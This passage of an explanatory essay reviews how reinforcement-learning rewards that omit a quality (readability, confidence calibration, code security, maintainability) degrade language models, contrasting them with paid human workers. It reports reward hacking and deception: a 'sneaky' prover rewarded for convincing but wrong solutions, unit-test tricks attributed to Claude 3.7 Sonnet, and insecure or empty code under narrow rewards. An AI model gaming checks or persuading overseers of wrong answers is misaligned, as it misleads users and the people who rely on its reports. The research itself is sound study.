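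A later version of the work, published in *Nature* in September 2025, had better evidence of degradation. Its supplementary material compared training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the language reward. The language consistency of the model's reasoning declined during training without the reward and held steady with it. Math scores were similar in both runs, and coding scores were slightly lower with the language reward.

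Language consistency is only a small part of readability. A page of English can be repetitive, skip steps or use unexplained symbols and still receive the full language reward.

### Solutions that people have to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics problems. To test how readable the models' written solutions were, they gave people a limited time to decide whether each one was right. According to OpenAI's summary, people made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging solutions from a model heavily optimised for correctness as when judging those from a less optimised one.

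This evidence is more direct than DeepSeek's because it compares different amounts of optimisation and measures what a reader can do with the text. It also applies to the solution the user sees, whereas R1-Zero's mixed languages appeared mainly in the reasoning before the answer. But the time limit probably matters, since a reader with ten minutes to spare may understand a solution that confuses someone in a hurry.

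The researchers' remedy was a game between models. A small *verifier* learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the *prover*, was rewarded in its helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. Over several rounds, people became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky prover's. Rewarding a model for being convincing is therefore safe only when the reward also depends on the solution being correct.

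The helpful prover gained about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone. The researchers called this loss a legibility tax.

### Conflict or drift

A reward conflicts with a quality if the model can earn more reward by giving up that quality. A quality can also drift when the reward doesn't depend on it, because training changes the model in other ways and nothing corrects the drift. For example, random rewards made Qwen models reason in code more often.

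Rewarding only correct answers clearly conflicts with abstention, because a guess with any chance of being right earns more than "I don't know". Qwen 3 4B almost stopped abstaining under this reward.

The change in stated confidence looks more like drift. Penalizing overconfidence lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points in Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment and by 0.3 in the test of Qwen 2.5 3B. The drops should have been much larger if overconfidence had been producing the models' extra correct answers.

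The direction of change also varies. Xuan and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with two kinds of tools and measured its confidence on questions it got wrong in every setup.

| Average confidence on wrong answers | No tools | Tools, no extra training | Tools and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search (NQ) | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Web search (HotpotQA) | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Running code (AIME 2024) | 97% | 92% | 87% |
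| Running code (MATH-500) | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Reinforcement learning made the model more confident in its wrong answers when it could search the web, and less confident in them when it could run code. The researchers suggest this is because search results are noisy but look like evidence, while running code gives definite feedback. The two versions also had different training methods and subjects, so the tools may not explain the whole difference. Still, the drop in confidence with code suggests that correctness rewards don't always favour overconfidence. The lowest confidence figure for wrong answers was 87 per cent, which is still far too high.

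When a reward conflicts with one quality, another can drift as a result. On questions without sources, Qwen 3 4B's average confidence rose by 13 points while its abstentions fell by 21 per hundred replies. Replacing abstentions with guesses would be enough to explain the rise if confidence was near zero for the abstentions and about 65 per cent for the guesses. This can't be confirmed from the published averages, which combine the two kinds of reply.

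The algorithm may also contribute. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found that dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, can make a model overconfident. Tan and colleagues left that step out, and their correctness-only models still became more confident, so the division can't be the only cause.

It is less clear whether readability conflicts with accuracy. The legibility tax suggests that it does, since the model became less accurate when trained to be easier to check. But the small verifier may also have rejected some correct solutions because it couldn't follow them, and such errors in the reward would slow learning even if writing clearly didn't itself reduce accuracy. DeepSeek's language reward reduced accuracy much less, but its requirement was also much easier to meet.

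Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) supports both explanations. It examined 14 reasoning models and found that most wrote partly unreadable reasoning followed by clear final answers. When Jose made a model continue from only the readable parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53 per cent, so the unreadable parts seem to have helped it answer correctly. But when the same model answered a question many times, its more readable attempts were no less accurate than the others. This fits drift, since a reward for correct answers would then not favour unreadable reasoning.

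*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) traced the mixing of Chinese and English to the stage of training that uses verifiable rewards. Forcing a model to reason in one language lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 by 5.6 percentage points. This suggests that switching can be useful, although a model that has learned to mix languages may do badly when suddenly restricted to one, even if it could have learned to reason equally well that way. The researchers also trained a small classifier to predict whether a switch would help or hurt. Accuracy rose when they used its predictions to choose which switches to allow, so some of the switches the model had learned were lowering its accuracy.

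## Code rewarded for passing tests

A checker for code runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) survey more than 50 papers and recommend such checks as the main reward wherever the code can run. They point out that security, efficiency and readability are hard to combine with correctness in a single score.

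Suppose a shop wants a function that lists a customer's orders, and the tests compare its output with the right lists for three customers. A program can pass these tests even if nobody can follow it, it duplicates a function the shop already has, it reads the whole database every time, or it lets an attacker read other customers' orders. Developers can write tests for speed and security, but ordinary tests of behaviour don't cover them. Untidy code also stays in the product, where somebody has to maintain it, whereas a user can ignore a model's unreadable reasoning.

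### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how often AI-written code that passes tests would satisfy a project's maintainers. Four active maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written to fix real issues. The issues came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that counts an issue as solved if the change passes a set of tests, and 265 of the changes had passed. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

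The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68 per cent. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34 per cent became 50. After this adjustment, acceptance averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. These two gaps imply that the average agent passed the tests on about 58 per cent of issues, and that maintainers would have accepted its change on about 23 per cent, or 33 per cent after the adjustment.

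The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI work as often as good human work. The study also counted every change that failed the tests as a rejection. That seems reasonable, since the maintainers reviewed 31 such changes, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where a valid fix had failed the tests.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only the second kind of rejection clearly involves a quality the reward left out, since a bug that the tests miss is a measurement error. Poor code quality therefore accounts for only part of the 24 points.

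METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. The agents had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments, and better prompts might have solved many of the problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, and because the issues were old, they might have recognised the human fixes. But they also ignored missing tests, which made the agents' work look better.

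In a smaller, earlier study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source libraries and passed the tests 38 per cent of the time. METR staff read 15 of the agent's changes and judged none ready to merge, not even the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. The staff estimated that the four needed an average of 26 more minutes of work each, about a third of the average time people took on the original tasks.

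Apart from errors in core function, these faults were about as common in the changes that failed the tests as in those that passed. If that were also true among attempts at the same task, good documentation would not covary with the reward, and further training on tests would have no systematic tendency to change it. But 15 changes, each from a different task, are far too few to establish this.

### Why the gap doesn't show a decline

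Both studies examined finished systems, so the missing documentation and clumsy style may have been there before any reinforcement learning began.

The differences between models in the maintainer study also don't fit a steady decline in code quality. According to METR, the step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 mostly turned changes that failed the tests into changes that failed only on code quality. This raises the number of quality rejections even though the agent's work has improved. The next step, from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

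The gap between tests and maintainers seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that led the benchmark when they were released, the estimate fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the data don't establish a trend.

The newest model in that study dates from 2025. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports results for thirteen models that were current in October 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. It is a single-author preprint that combines experiments with a review of 628 studies. Claude models screened the studies and extracted their data, and Kadam checked the decisions.

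Across the thirteen models, those that solved more new programming-contest problems also wrote code with fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines (a correlation of −0.96) and fewer security issues (−0.97). Solving more problems was only weakly correlated with faster code (0.22). These correlations are evidence against the idea that models good at passing tests generally write worse code. They can't isolate the effect of a reward, because stronger models differ from weaker ones in size, data and every stage of training.

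The gaps had not disappeared, however. On SusVibes, a benchmark of repository tasks, the leading models' pass rates were 38 to 44 percentage points higher on functional tests than on security tests. On another benchmark, FrontierCode, scores fell by only 1 to 8 points when they also included quality. That is much less than METR's 24 points, but a language model applied FrontierCode's quality rubric, and a model may be easier to satisfy than a maintainer.

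### Training with and without a reward for speed

Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about the reward itself in *RLPF* (reinforcement learning from performance feedback). They trained the language model Qwen3-32B several times on the same 1,413 programming tasks, changing only the reward, and tested it on 306 others. Each task came with a simple working program and a faster one by an expert.

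Their full reward depends on how much of the gap between those two programs the model closes. Suppose the simple program takes 10 seconds and the expert's takes 2. A correct program that takes 4 seconds closes 6 seconds of the 8-second gap and earns 0.75, plus a bonus of 0.16 for beating the simple program. A correct program that takes 12 seconds earns 0.15, the minimum for a correct program. A program that fails earns between −0.05 and 0.10, depending on how far it gets before failing. A reward for correctness alone would give the 4-second and 12-second programs the same score.

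The table gives numbers of test tasks out of 306, calculated from the published percentages. A program counts as slow if it is correct but no faster than the simple version.

| Reward | Correct | Correct and fast | Correct but slow | Slow share of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34 | 25 | 9 | 26.5% |
| Correctness only | 153 | 97 | 56 | 36.6% |
| Running time only | 116 | 97 | 19 | 16.4% |
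| Full reward without credit for partial progress | 121 | 95 | 26 | 21.5% |
| Full reward | 167 | 142 | 25 | 15.0% |

Training for correctness alone produced nearly as many correct programs as training with the full reward, but more than twice as many slow ones.

It is less clear that speed fell below its starting level. The number of fast, correct programs almost quadrupled, from 25 to 97. The share of correct programs that were slow rose from 26.5 to 36.6 per cent, but the starting share is based on only 34 programs. If three or four more of those had been slow, the two shares would have been about equal.

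The two shares also describe different tasks. The starting model could solve only 34 of them, and these may have been the ones where a fast solution was easy to find. One hint of this is that 50 per cent of its correct programs matched the expert's speed, compared with only 47 per cent for the model trained with the full reward, even though that reward included speed. Comparing speeds only on problems that both models solved would avoid this problem. Jing and colleagues did this on a second benchmark, where the full reward made programs 3.9 per cent faster than the starting model's, but they don't report the same comparison for the correctness-only model.

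The table also makes it less likely that leaving out speed did much harm. Three of the trained models each wrote between 95 and 97 fast, correct programs, and one of the three had no reward for speed. It wrote as many fast programs as the model trained on running time alone, along with more slow ones. Only the model trained on the full reward did better, and that reward differs from the correctness-only one by including both speed and credit for partial progress. The researchers used one random seed throughout and say their results can't establish that every part of the reward is necessary.

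Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* why developers might still leave speed out. When they simply added running time to the reward, small measurement errors and unstable training could overwhelm the signal. The resulting programs were barely faster, and more of them could fail. After improving the timing tests, the reward and the training algorithm, they got a 32-billion-parameter model that won up to 83 per cent of speed comparisons with one trained in the standard way. Kadam cites a study in which programs' running time varied by 12 per cent between runs, while the number of processor instructions varied by 0.03 per cent. A reward based on instruction counts would be steadier, although fewer instructions don't always mean a shorter running time.

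### When security fell and maintainability held

The clearest case of a decline is in security. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder models, each with one of three rewards: the share of tests passed, a pass or fail from a program that looks for defects in the code, or a combination of the two. They kept the rest of the training the same and reported results for the starting model.

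In one set of tasks, SafeSQL, the model writes code that queries a database. An insecure program inserts the user's text directly into the database command, so an attacker can type in a command of their own. A secure program passes the user's text separately, so the database treats it only as data. Both programs return the right rows for ordinary input, so both pass a test that uses only ordinary input.

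The other two sets were SecCodePLT+, which covers a wider range of security weaknesses, and APPS+. On APPS+, the defect checker looks for problems that make code harder to maintain, such as missing or inconsistent data types. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Share of tasks | Starting model | Tests only | Defect check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SafeSQL** | | | | |
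| Passes the tests | 65% | 87% | 64% | 86% |
| Passes the security check | 88% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| Passes both | 59% | 4% | 64% | 86% |
| **SecCodePLT+** | | | | |
| Passes the tests | 30% | 78% | 34% | 76% |
| Passes the security check | 39% | 35% | 84% | 83% |
| Passes both | 11% | 29% | 29% | 62% |
| **APPS+** | | | | |
| Passes the tests | 59% | 67% | 56% | 67% |
| Passes the maintainability check | 16% | 15% | 94% | 92% |
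| Passes both | 11% | 12% | 54% | 62% |

On SafeSQL, training on tests alone cut the largest model's share of secure programs from 88 to 6 per cent. The share fell from 46 to 8 per cent for the model with 3 billion parameters and from 54 to 5 per cent for the one with half a billion. The largest model's share of programs that were both correct and secure also fell, from 59 to 4 per cent, so the decline was not only due to losing broken programs that had looked secure because they did nothing.

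The defect checker is designed to favor false alarms over missed defects, so some of the programs it flagged may have been safe. The test also had only 85 tasks, but a fall from 75 secure programs to 5 is too large for the small sample to explain.

The same kind of reward had little effect on maintainability scores in APPS+, where the two larger models stayed within about one point of their starting levels. The security score on SecCodePLT+ fell by 4 points for the largest model and by 22 points for the smallest. The share of the largest model's programs that were both correct and secure still rose from 11 to 29 per cent, because it passed many more tests. Leaving a quality out of the reward therefore caused a collapse on one set of tasks, a smaller drop on another and almost no change on a third.

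The covariance rule for trained policies should help explain the difference, but the published figures don't allow a proper check. On SafeSQL, 67 per cent of the largest starting model's secure programs passed all the tests, compared with 50 per cent of its insecure ones. From those figures, one would have predicted a slight improvement in security. But the rule requires comparing attempts at the same task, and these programs were written for different tasks. Only ten of them were insecure.

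There was little lasting conflict between security and correctness. The model trained on both passed the SafeSQL tests 86 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the model trained on tests alone. The tests-only model solved about one more task in 85, but lost nearly all its security. Pasting the user's text into the command may be easier to learn first, and once a model has learned to do it, a reward based only on tests provides no incentive to change.

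### Rewarding quality without correctness

A reward that leaves out whether the code works can also go wrong. In early experiments, Yao and colleagues rewarded a model only when the checker found no defects in its code, and the model learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments. An empty program has no security holes, just as an answer of "Unknown" with zero confidence is perfectly calibrated.

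The collapse was less general in later experiments. With only the defect check as a reward, the largest model kept most of its ability to pass tests, and on SecCodePLT+ it passed slightly more of them. The smallest model did collapse on APPS+, where its success on the tests fell from 20 to 4 per cent while it passed the maintainability check almost every time. The later training setup gave a penalty of 1 for code that failed to run, which may have ruled out some useless programs, though an empty program can run without errors.

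Kadam found similar weaknesses in other automatic measures of quality. In one study, effectively empty output got a perfect score on a common maintainability index. In another, human reviewers rejected 55 per cent of the revisions that passed a security analyser. The analyser was supposed to detect good code and didn't, so these failures come from poor measurement as well as omission.

Adding tests to the reward prevents the emptiest solutions, but the analyser still improves only the aspects of quality that it can detect. Kadam fine-tuned two Gemma models in three ways, including reinforcement learning on tests and analyser findings together, and compared them with a simpler method that draws four programs from the original model and keeps the one with the best analyser results. Fine-tuning removed a further 2.5 to 6.7 maintainability problems per thousand lines, as counted by analysers,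 but a judge model's rating of the code changed by at most 0.17 on a five-point scale.

### Code that agents keep extending

Most of these tests check a program once, soon after the model has written it, but poor structure causes more trouble later, when somebody has to add a feature. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) therefore had 15 coding agents build programs in stages, extending their own code each time, across 36 problems with 196 stages. At each stage the agent gets the new requirements and its existing code, but not the earlier conversation or the tests.

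In the first stage of one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, and later stages add more powerful searches and three more languages. An agent that builds its first version around Python can pass every test at the first stage, but has to rewrite much of its code at the second. A reward based only on the first stage would be the same for that version as for one designed for expansion.

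The researchers measured *erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They first give each function a mass:

$$\text{mass} = \text{number of independent paths} \times \sqrt{\text{lines of code}}$$

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has one function with 12 paths and 36 lines, and three functions with 4 paths and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 72 and the small ones 16 each, so erosion is 72 out of 120, or 60 per cent. If the agent adds the next feature inside the large function, which grows to 15 paths and 49 lines, erosion rises to 69 per cent. If it instead writes another small function like the other three, the program could pass the same tests, but erosion falls to 53 per cent.

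Erosion rose during 77 per cent of the agents' attempts. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy, rose during 75.5 per cent. No agent solved any problem from start to finish. The best one, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8 per cent of the stages.

The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. The human projects also got worse over time, but less often and by smaller amounts. The verbosity comparison may be somewhat unfair, since the researchers based some of their 137 rules for wordy code on patterns they had seen agents produce. The human developers could also stop to tidy up, whereas the agents had instructions only to solve the problem and keep track of the software it needed.

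Prompts asking for good code lowered initial verbosity by up to about a third, but the code then got worse at the same rate as without them. The prompts also raised the cost per stage by 12 per cent on average and lowered correctness by 2.3 percentage points.

Orlanski and colleagues tested finished agents and didn't train models with different rewards, so none of this shows that rewards for passing tests cause the decay. The decay happened while the agents worked, with no further training, so a fixed habit of adding each new feature in the easiest place could explain it. The agents may have learned that habit from the rewards or from human code.

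The differences between successive models don't establish a single cause either. Average erosion fell from 0.73 in GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 in GPT-5.5, and verbosity from 0.50 to 0.32. From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7, erosion rose from 0.70 to 0.76 and verbosity from 0.43 to 0.48. To find out whether the reward matters, a researcher could train one copy of a model on single tasks and another on whole sequences, then compare the code they write. Training on whole sequences would indirectly reward good structure at earlier stages if it made the tests at later stages easier to pass.

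### How often researchers measure what they don't target

Few experiments in this field track an unrewarded quality. Kadam's review covers 628 studies that tried to improve the readability, speed or security of generated code. Only 70 of them measured any of these qualities other than the one they targeted, including 15 of the 124 studies that changed the model through training. By contrast, 526 of the 628 studies measured correctness.

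A second person, who couldn't see the language model's decisions, checked a sample of the extracted data and agreed with 86 per cent of the entries. The count of 70 may therefore be off, but errors at that rate probably wouldn't change the conclusion that most studies look only at the quality they target. For most of the published methods, nobody has checked whether the other qualities got better or worse. A method for making code faster might also make it harder to read, or it might make it simpler by removing unnecessary work.

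## How people and gradient-trained models respond differently

In the earlier numerical examples, a reward for quantity had exactly the same effect on the worker and on the trained policy, but through very different processes. The worker weighs her pay against the effort and her feelings about careless work. The policy changes because training makes many small adjustments to the probabilities of its outputs. Someone who knows only the numbers could easily mispredict what happens when the pay rule changes or a new shortcut appears.

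### What keeps up a quality that nobody pays for

The factory workers in Fujian took considerable care on flat pay, although nobody could trace a mistake to the person who made it. Guilt, pride in the work, a wish to repay a decent employer and concern for reputation could all produce such care. The evidence for reputation is fairly good, since Safelite's installers knew whose bad work they were redoing and pressed those colleagues to improve. The evidence for a wish to repay the employer is weaker, since quality didn't clearly improve when Al-Ubaydli and colleagues doubled the envelope packers' wage.

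A policy has no colleagues to face. It has the habits of the starting model, and the KL penalty charges it for leaving them. Suppose a model can do a task carefully or carelessly, and starts out careless once in a hundred attempts. The careless way earns one extra point because the reward leaves out care. Under the formula for the ideal policy, the odds of carelessness grow by a factor of $e^{\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the optimisation pressure:

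| Pressure, $\eta$ | Careless attempts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 99.6% |

The model becomes careless half the time when the extra reward reaches $\beta \ln 99$, or about 4.6 times the strength of the KL penalty. A person may also have a threshold for acting against their conscience, but the model's threshold depends only on how rare the careless output was at the start and on the $\beta$ that the developer picked. If the starting model leaves a database open to attackers as often as it misspells a comment, the penalty protects against both equally, whereas most people would want a much bigger bribe to leave the database open. The extra reward needed also grows slowly as the lapse gets rarer. For a lapse that the starting model commits once in a million attempts, it is 13.8$\beta$, three times as much.

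The penalty also preserves bad habits. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent. The user values neutral replies at 2 and left-leaning ones at 1. With these values as the reward and $\eta$ at 1, the probability of a neutral reply rises to only 23 per cent. If the developer exaggerates the user's preference by setting the rewards at 3 and 0, it rises to 69 per cent.

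Wang, Lin and colleagues prove that, for rewards within a fixed range, the best choice is always to exaggerate, giving the maximum to replies above some threshold and nothing to those below it. The proof assumes that the developer's estimate of what the user values is complete. With two replies, widening the reward gap from 1 to 3 has the same effect as tripling the pressure, so any quality the estimate leaves out also loses protection.

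The coding experiments by Yao and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether habit can stand in for conscience. Training on tests alone barely changed the two larger models' maintainability scores, but it almost eliminated secure programs on the database tasks. The largest model had usually written secure programs for those tasks before this training, so a well-established good habit was evidently not enough to preserve security.

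But conscience doesn't always keep people careful. The Fujian workers who had been on flat pay made more mistakes once they had a bonus for speed. Some of their original care may also have been habit, since people who have packed clocks for years don't decide to be careful with each one. And a language model's good habits come largely from text by people who did care about their work. Habit seems a tolerable substitute for conscience while the pressure is low and careless outputs are rare. The two differ most when a lapse does serious harm, because the harm may make a person hesitate but doesn't increase the KL penalty.

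### A letter and a score

The workers in Fujian sped up the same day they read a letter saying that units above a target would earn a bonus. They didn't first have to discover by trial that fast work paid. People also infer things that a contract doesn't say. The envelope packers apparently took a piece rate as a sign that somebody might check their work, and they became more careful.

A policy is normally not told about its reward. Training changes it only through the scores of the outputs it has produced. Workers would notice at once if an employer halved their piece rate, but if a developer using GRPO halved every reward, the policy would change almost exactly as before, because the algorithm divides by the spread of the rewards. A change in the reward matters only when it changes how some outputs score relative to others.

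Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that many researchers overlook this difference and expect a sufficiently capable trained system to want reward as a worker wants wages. As a counterexample, Turner describes someone who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Few of those thoughts were about reward, so the person comes to like pizza and evenings with friends. Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater" so that the term doesn't imply something pleasant or desired.

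The same reasoning applies to a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens whatever made the robot recognise trash and pick it up. If the robot later learns that the button changes how it behaves, it still has no trained tendency to press the button. If it cares about clearing trash, it also has a reason not to press it, because doing so would make it care about buttons.

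Turner defines a *reward optimiser* strictly, as a system that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Training selects for high reward, but it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, so selection alone doesn't show that training must produce reward optimisers. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, the successful agents may be seeking reward, the goal or red things. Turner also points to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly want other things.

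Textbook theorems prove that some algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Value iteration, for instance, repeatedly passes the value of a distant reward back to the situations that lead to it. Turner objects that these theorems assume far more exploration than any real agent can do. A person who tried everything at least once would try cocaine, and a robot that did so would soon wreck itself.

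When a reward leaves out a quality, it matters mostly after training which of these pictures is right. A support model trained on closed tickets might have learned to solve problems, to soothe customers or to get tickets closed by any means, and all three could earn the same reward in training. If the company later gave the model a button that closes any ticket, a model that had learned to solve problems or soothe customers might ignore it, while one that had learned to get tickets closed would press it. A worker paid per closed ticket would understand that pressing the button earns money.

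### When a trained model does pursue reward

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to *model-free policy gradient* methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly instead of learning to predict their consequences and plan. The best objection to the essay's claim applies even to these methods. It appears in a 2024 discussion thread, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, and uses a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward.

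A simple network with no input learns that the left lever gives a reward and always pulls it. If the experimenter moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one, and more training only slowly undoes the habit. This agrees with Turner. Suppose the experimenter instead trains a network with a memory, feeds it the history of its rewards, and occasionally switches which lever is rewarded. After a switch, this network might pull the wrong lever five times and then change to the other without further training. The outer algorithm is still model-free, but the network it produced adjusts its choices to the rewards it receives.

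The network has in effect learned to weigh evidence. Suppose the better lever gives a reward 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. Each failure on the lever that had been better multiplies the odds of a recent swap by 1.5, so five in a row outweigh prior odds of 7 to 1 against a swap. This behaviour is much closer to that of a worker who notices that the bonus has moved to a different product and switches to it.

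The example refutes the strong claim that a model-free method can't produce a system that pursues reward, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces one. The network received its past rewards as input, and it had to track them because the right answer kept changing. A model that writes a single reply to a customer never receives its score as input. A coding agent that can run tests and try again is more like the network, since it can roughly estimate its reward from the test results.

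The thread also includes clearer cases. Best-of-*n* sampling and AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches ahead for moves likely to win, both optimise reward by design. Contributors disagree about people. One argues that people do pursue reward but do it badly, although he or she notes that people make sacrifices and mostly say they would refuse a machine that simulated a perfect life.

The question is harder for language models because they have already been trained on a lot of text about rewards and tests before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about rewards and tests can come up in their reasoning. Turner writes that the essay doesn't analyse this case, but by Turner's argument, training would strengthen those thoughts whenever they led to a high score.

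One reviewer, who largely agrees with the essay, calls Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tricks for passing unit tests a real example of reward-seeking. That's plausible, but the tricks don't meet Turner's definition. A model that writes in the expected answers may just have a habit that scored well in the past. To tell habit from reward-seeking, a researcher would need to change the test or tell the model about a new way to score, then see whether its behaviour changes to match.

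People also learn while they act, whereas a model with a training cut-off acts only after its training ends, as *Two notions of a goal* (2025) points out. A worker who hears that inspections have ended can become careless the next week, but a deployed model with fixed weights will stay as careful or careless as it was, unless it has learned to react to such news.

### What brings the response to an end

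People get tired, and they may decide they have earned enough. Suppose a typist in Shenzhen had wanted 60 yuan a day and no more. She would have needed to type 50 questionnaires at 1.2 yuan each, but only 40 at 1.5 yuan. She could have used the time saved to check her work, or gone home. A higher piece rate would then have lowered the quantity and perhaps raised the quality. Tiredness protects quality less reliably, because a tired worker may slow down and still make more mistakes.

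A worker can also leave. At Safelite, part of the rise in output came from productive installers becoming more likely to stay. The average level of care could fall in a similar way if slow, careful people leave a firm that pays only for speed, even if everyone who remains works as before.

A policy has no equivalent of having earned enough. The judge scored about a million answers in each of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, whereas a Fujian worker had the bonus for one day. A trick that the starting model used once in 100,000 answers would have come up about ten times in a run even if training had never made it more common. Under GRPO, a single success among 16 pass-or-fail answers gets an advantage of about +3.9, so training can pick up a rare trick quickly once it appears.

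A worker can think of a shortcut she has never used as soon as she learns that nobody checks the labels, but a policy must produce the shortcut at least once before training can reinforce it. This difference has shrunk now that models reason at length before they answer, because a model may work out a shortcut in its reasoning on the first attempt. Whether a model finds the shortcut depends on what the starting model knows as well as on the number of samples.

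Training can also stop changing the policy because its answers all get the same reward. With a pass-or-fail reward, this happens once the policy always passes. A graded reward, such as a rubric, can keep distinguishing between answers for much longer, so training may continue until the developer stops it. That can be too late if the developer watches only the reward.

### Pay that weakens the motive

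In the multitask model, a worker's conscience is fixed, and the question is how much money it takes to outweigh it. Some experiments suggest that paying people changes their conscience, or at least their interest in the task. Economists call this *crowding out*.

The best-known evidence comes from Gneezy and Rustichini's *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000). Students in Haifa were paid 60 shekels to take an IQ test. Some got nothing more, while others also got 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. The groups that got 1 and 3 shekels did best, with almost the same average score. The group that got 0.1 shekel, worth about three US cents, scored lowest, significantly below the students who got no extra pay.

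In another of their experiments, 180 Israeli pupils collected donations door to door. According to a summary by the consultancy Zviran, pay worsened the pupils' results, although among paid pupils, higher pay worked better than lower pay.

Both experiments measured the same thing they paid participants for, so they are only indirect evidence about a quality that pay leaves out. In one way, the results are more worrying for such a quality, because a large enough payment for correct answers can make up for lost interest in giving them, but an unpaid quality has no payment to offset the loss. If a bonus for speed weakens a worker's pride in the job generally, her accuracy can suffer even when she could work faster without taking less care.

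Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, offer an explanation that doesn't require people to be irrational. The employer often knows more than the worker about how dull the job is, or how likely the worker is to do it well. An offer of extra money can therefore lead the worker to think that the job is duller than she expected, or that she is less likely to do it well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker thinks a new task has an 80 per cent chance of being interesting, and believes that employers offer a bonus for a quarter of interesting tasks and three quarters of dull ones. For her, that chance drops to 57 per cent if she is offered a bonus and rises to 92 per cent if she isn't.

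If she values interesting work at 10 yuan a day, she expects about 3.5 yuan less enjoyment with the offer than without it. A bonus of 2 yuan would therefore leave her less motivated than no bonus, and one of 5 yuan would leave her more motivated. "Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All", by Gneezy and Rustichini, describes the same pattern. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that such incentives have a weak effect in the short run and can discourage people in the long run, because people still believe the bad news conveyed by the offer after the payments stop.

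The envelope packers seem to have reasoned in the same way but reached a more favorable conclusion. So what people infer from a pay scheme can protect an unpaid quality or undermine it. Dessi and Rustichini (2011) designed an experiment to separate Bénabou and Tirole's explanation of the Haifa result from a rival one, which they call the incomplete contract hypothesis. One way to understand it is that a student paid a flat fee assumes that the deal includes doing her best, while a student paid three cents per answer assumes that the price covers her effort and that she therefore doesn't have to try very hard.

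Researchers disagree about how large crowding out is. A critique quoted by Decision Science News compares the median scores in the Haifa experiment. The largest gap between medians was 13 correct answers, between 24 in the 0.1-shekel group and 37 in the 1-shekel group. Scores varied more than that among students within the 1-shekel group, where the first and third quartiles were at least 13 answers apart and the best and worst students were 34 apart.

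This is a fair warning against treating pay as the main cause of performance, but it doesn't show that the effect is due to chance. With about 40 students in each group and scores this spread out, chance would typically separate two medians by about three answers. The gap of 13 is also between low pay and higher pay, while crowding out is the smaller gap between low pay and no pay.

Other evidence suggests that the effect is far from universal. In Shenzhen, the piece rate affected interns who found the job meaningful about as much as it affected the rest. Shaw and Gupta call the idea that money erodes intrinsic motivation a myth. *Don't pay the highly motivated too much* (Dorner and Lancsar, 2023) starts from the prediction that crowding out is more likely in people who are strongly motivated to begin with. If the prediction is right, it could explain some of the disagreement, and employers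 should worry most about the people who were maintaining quality without being paid for it.

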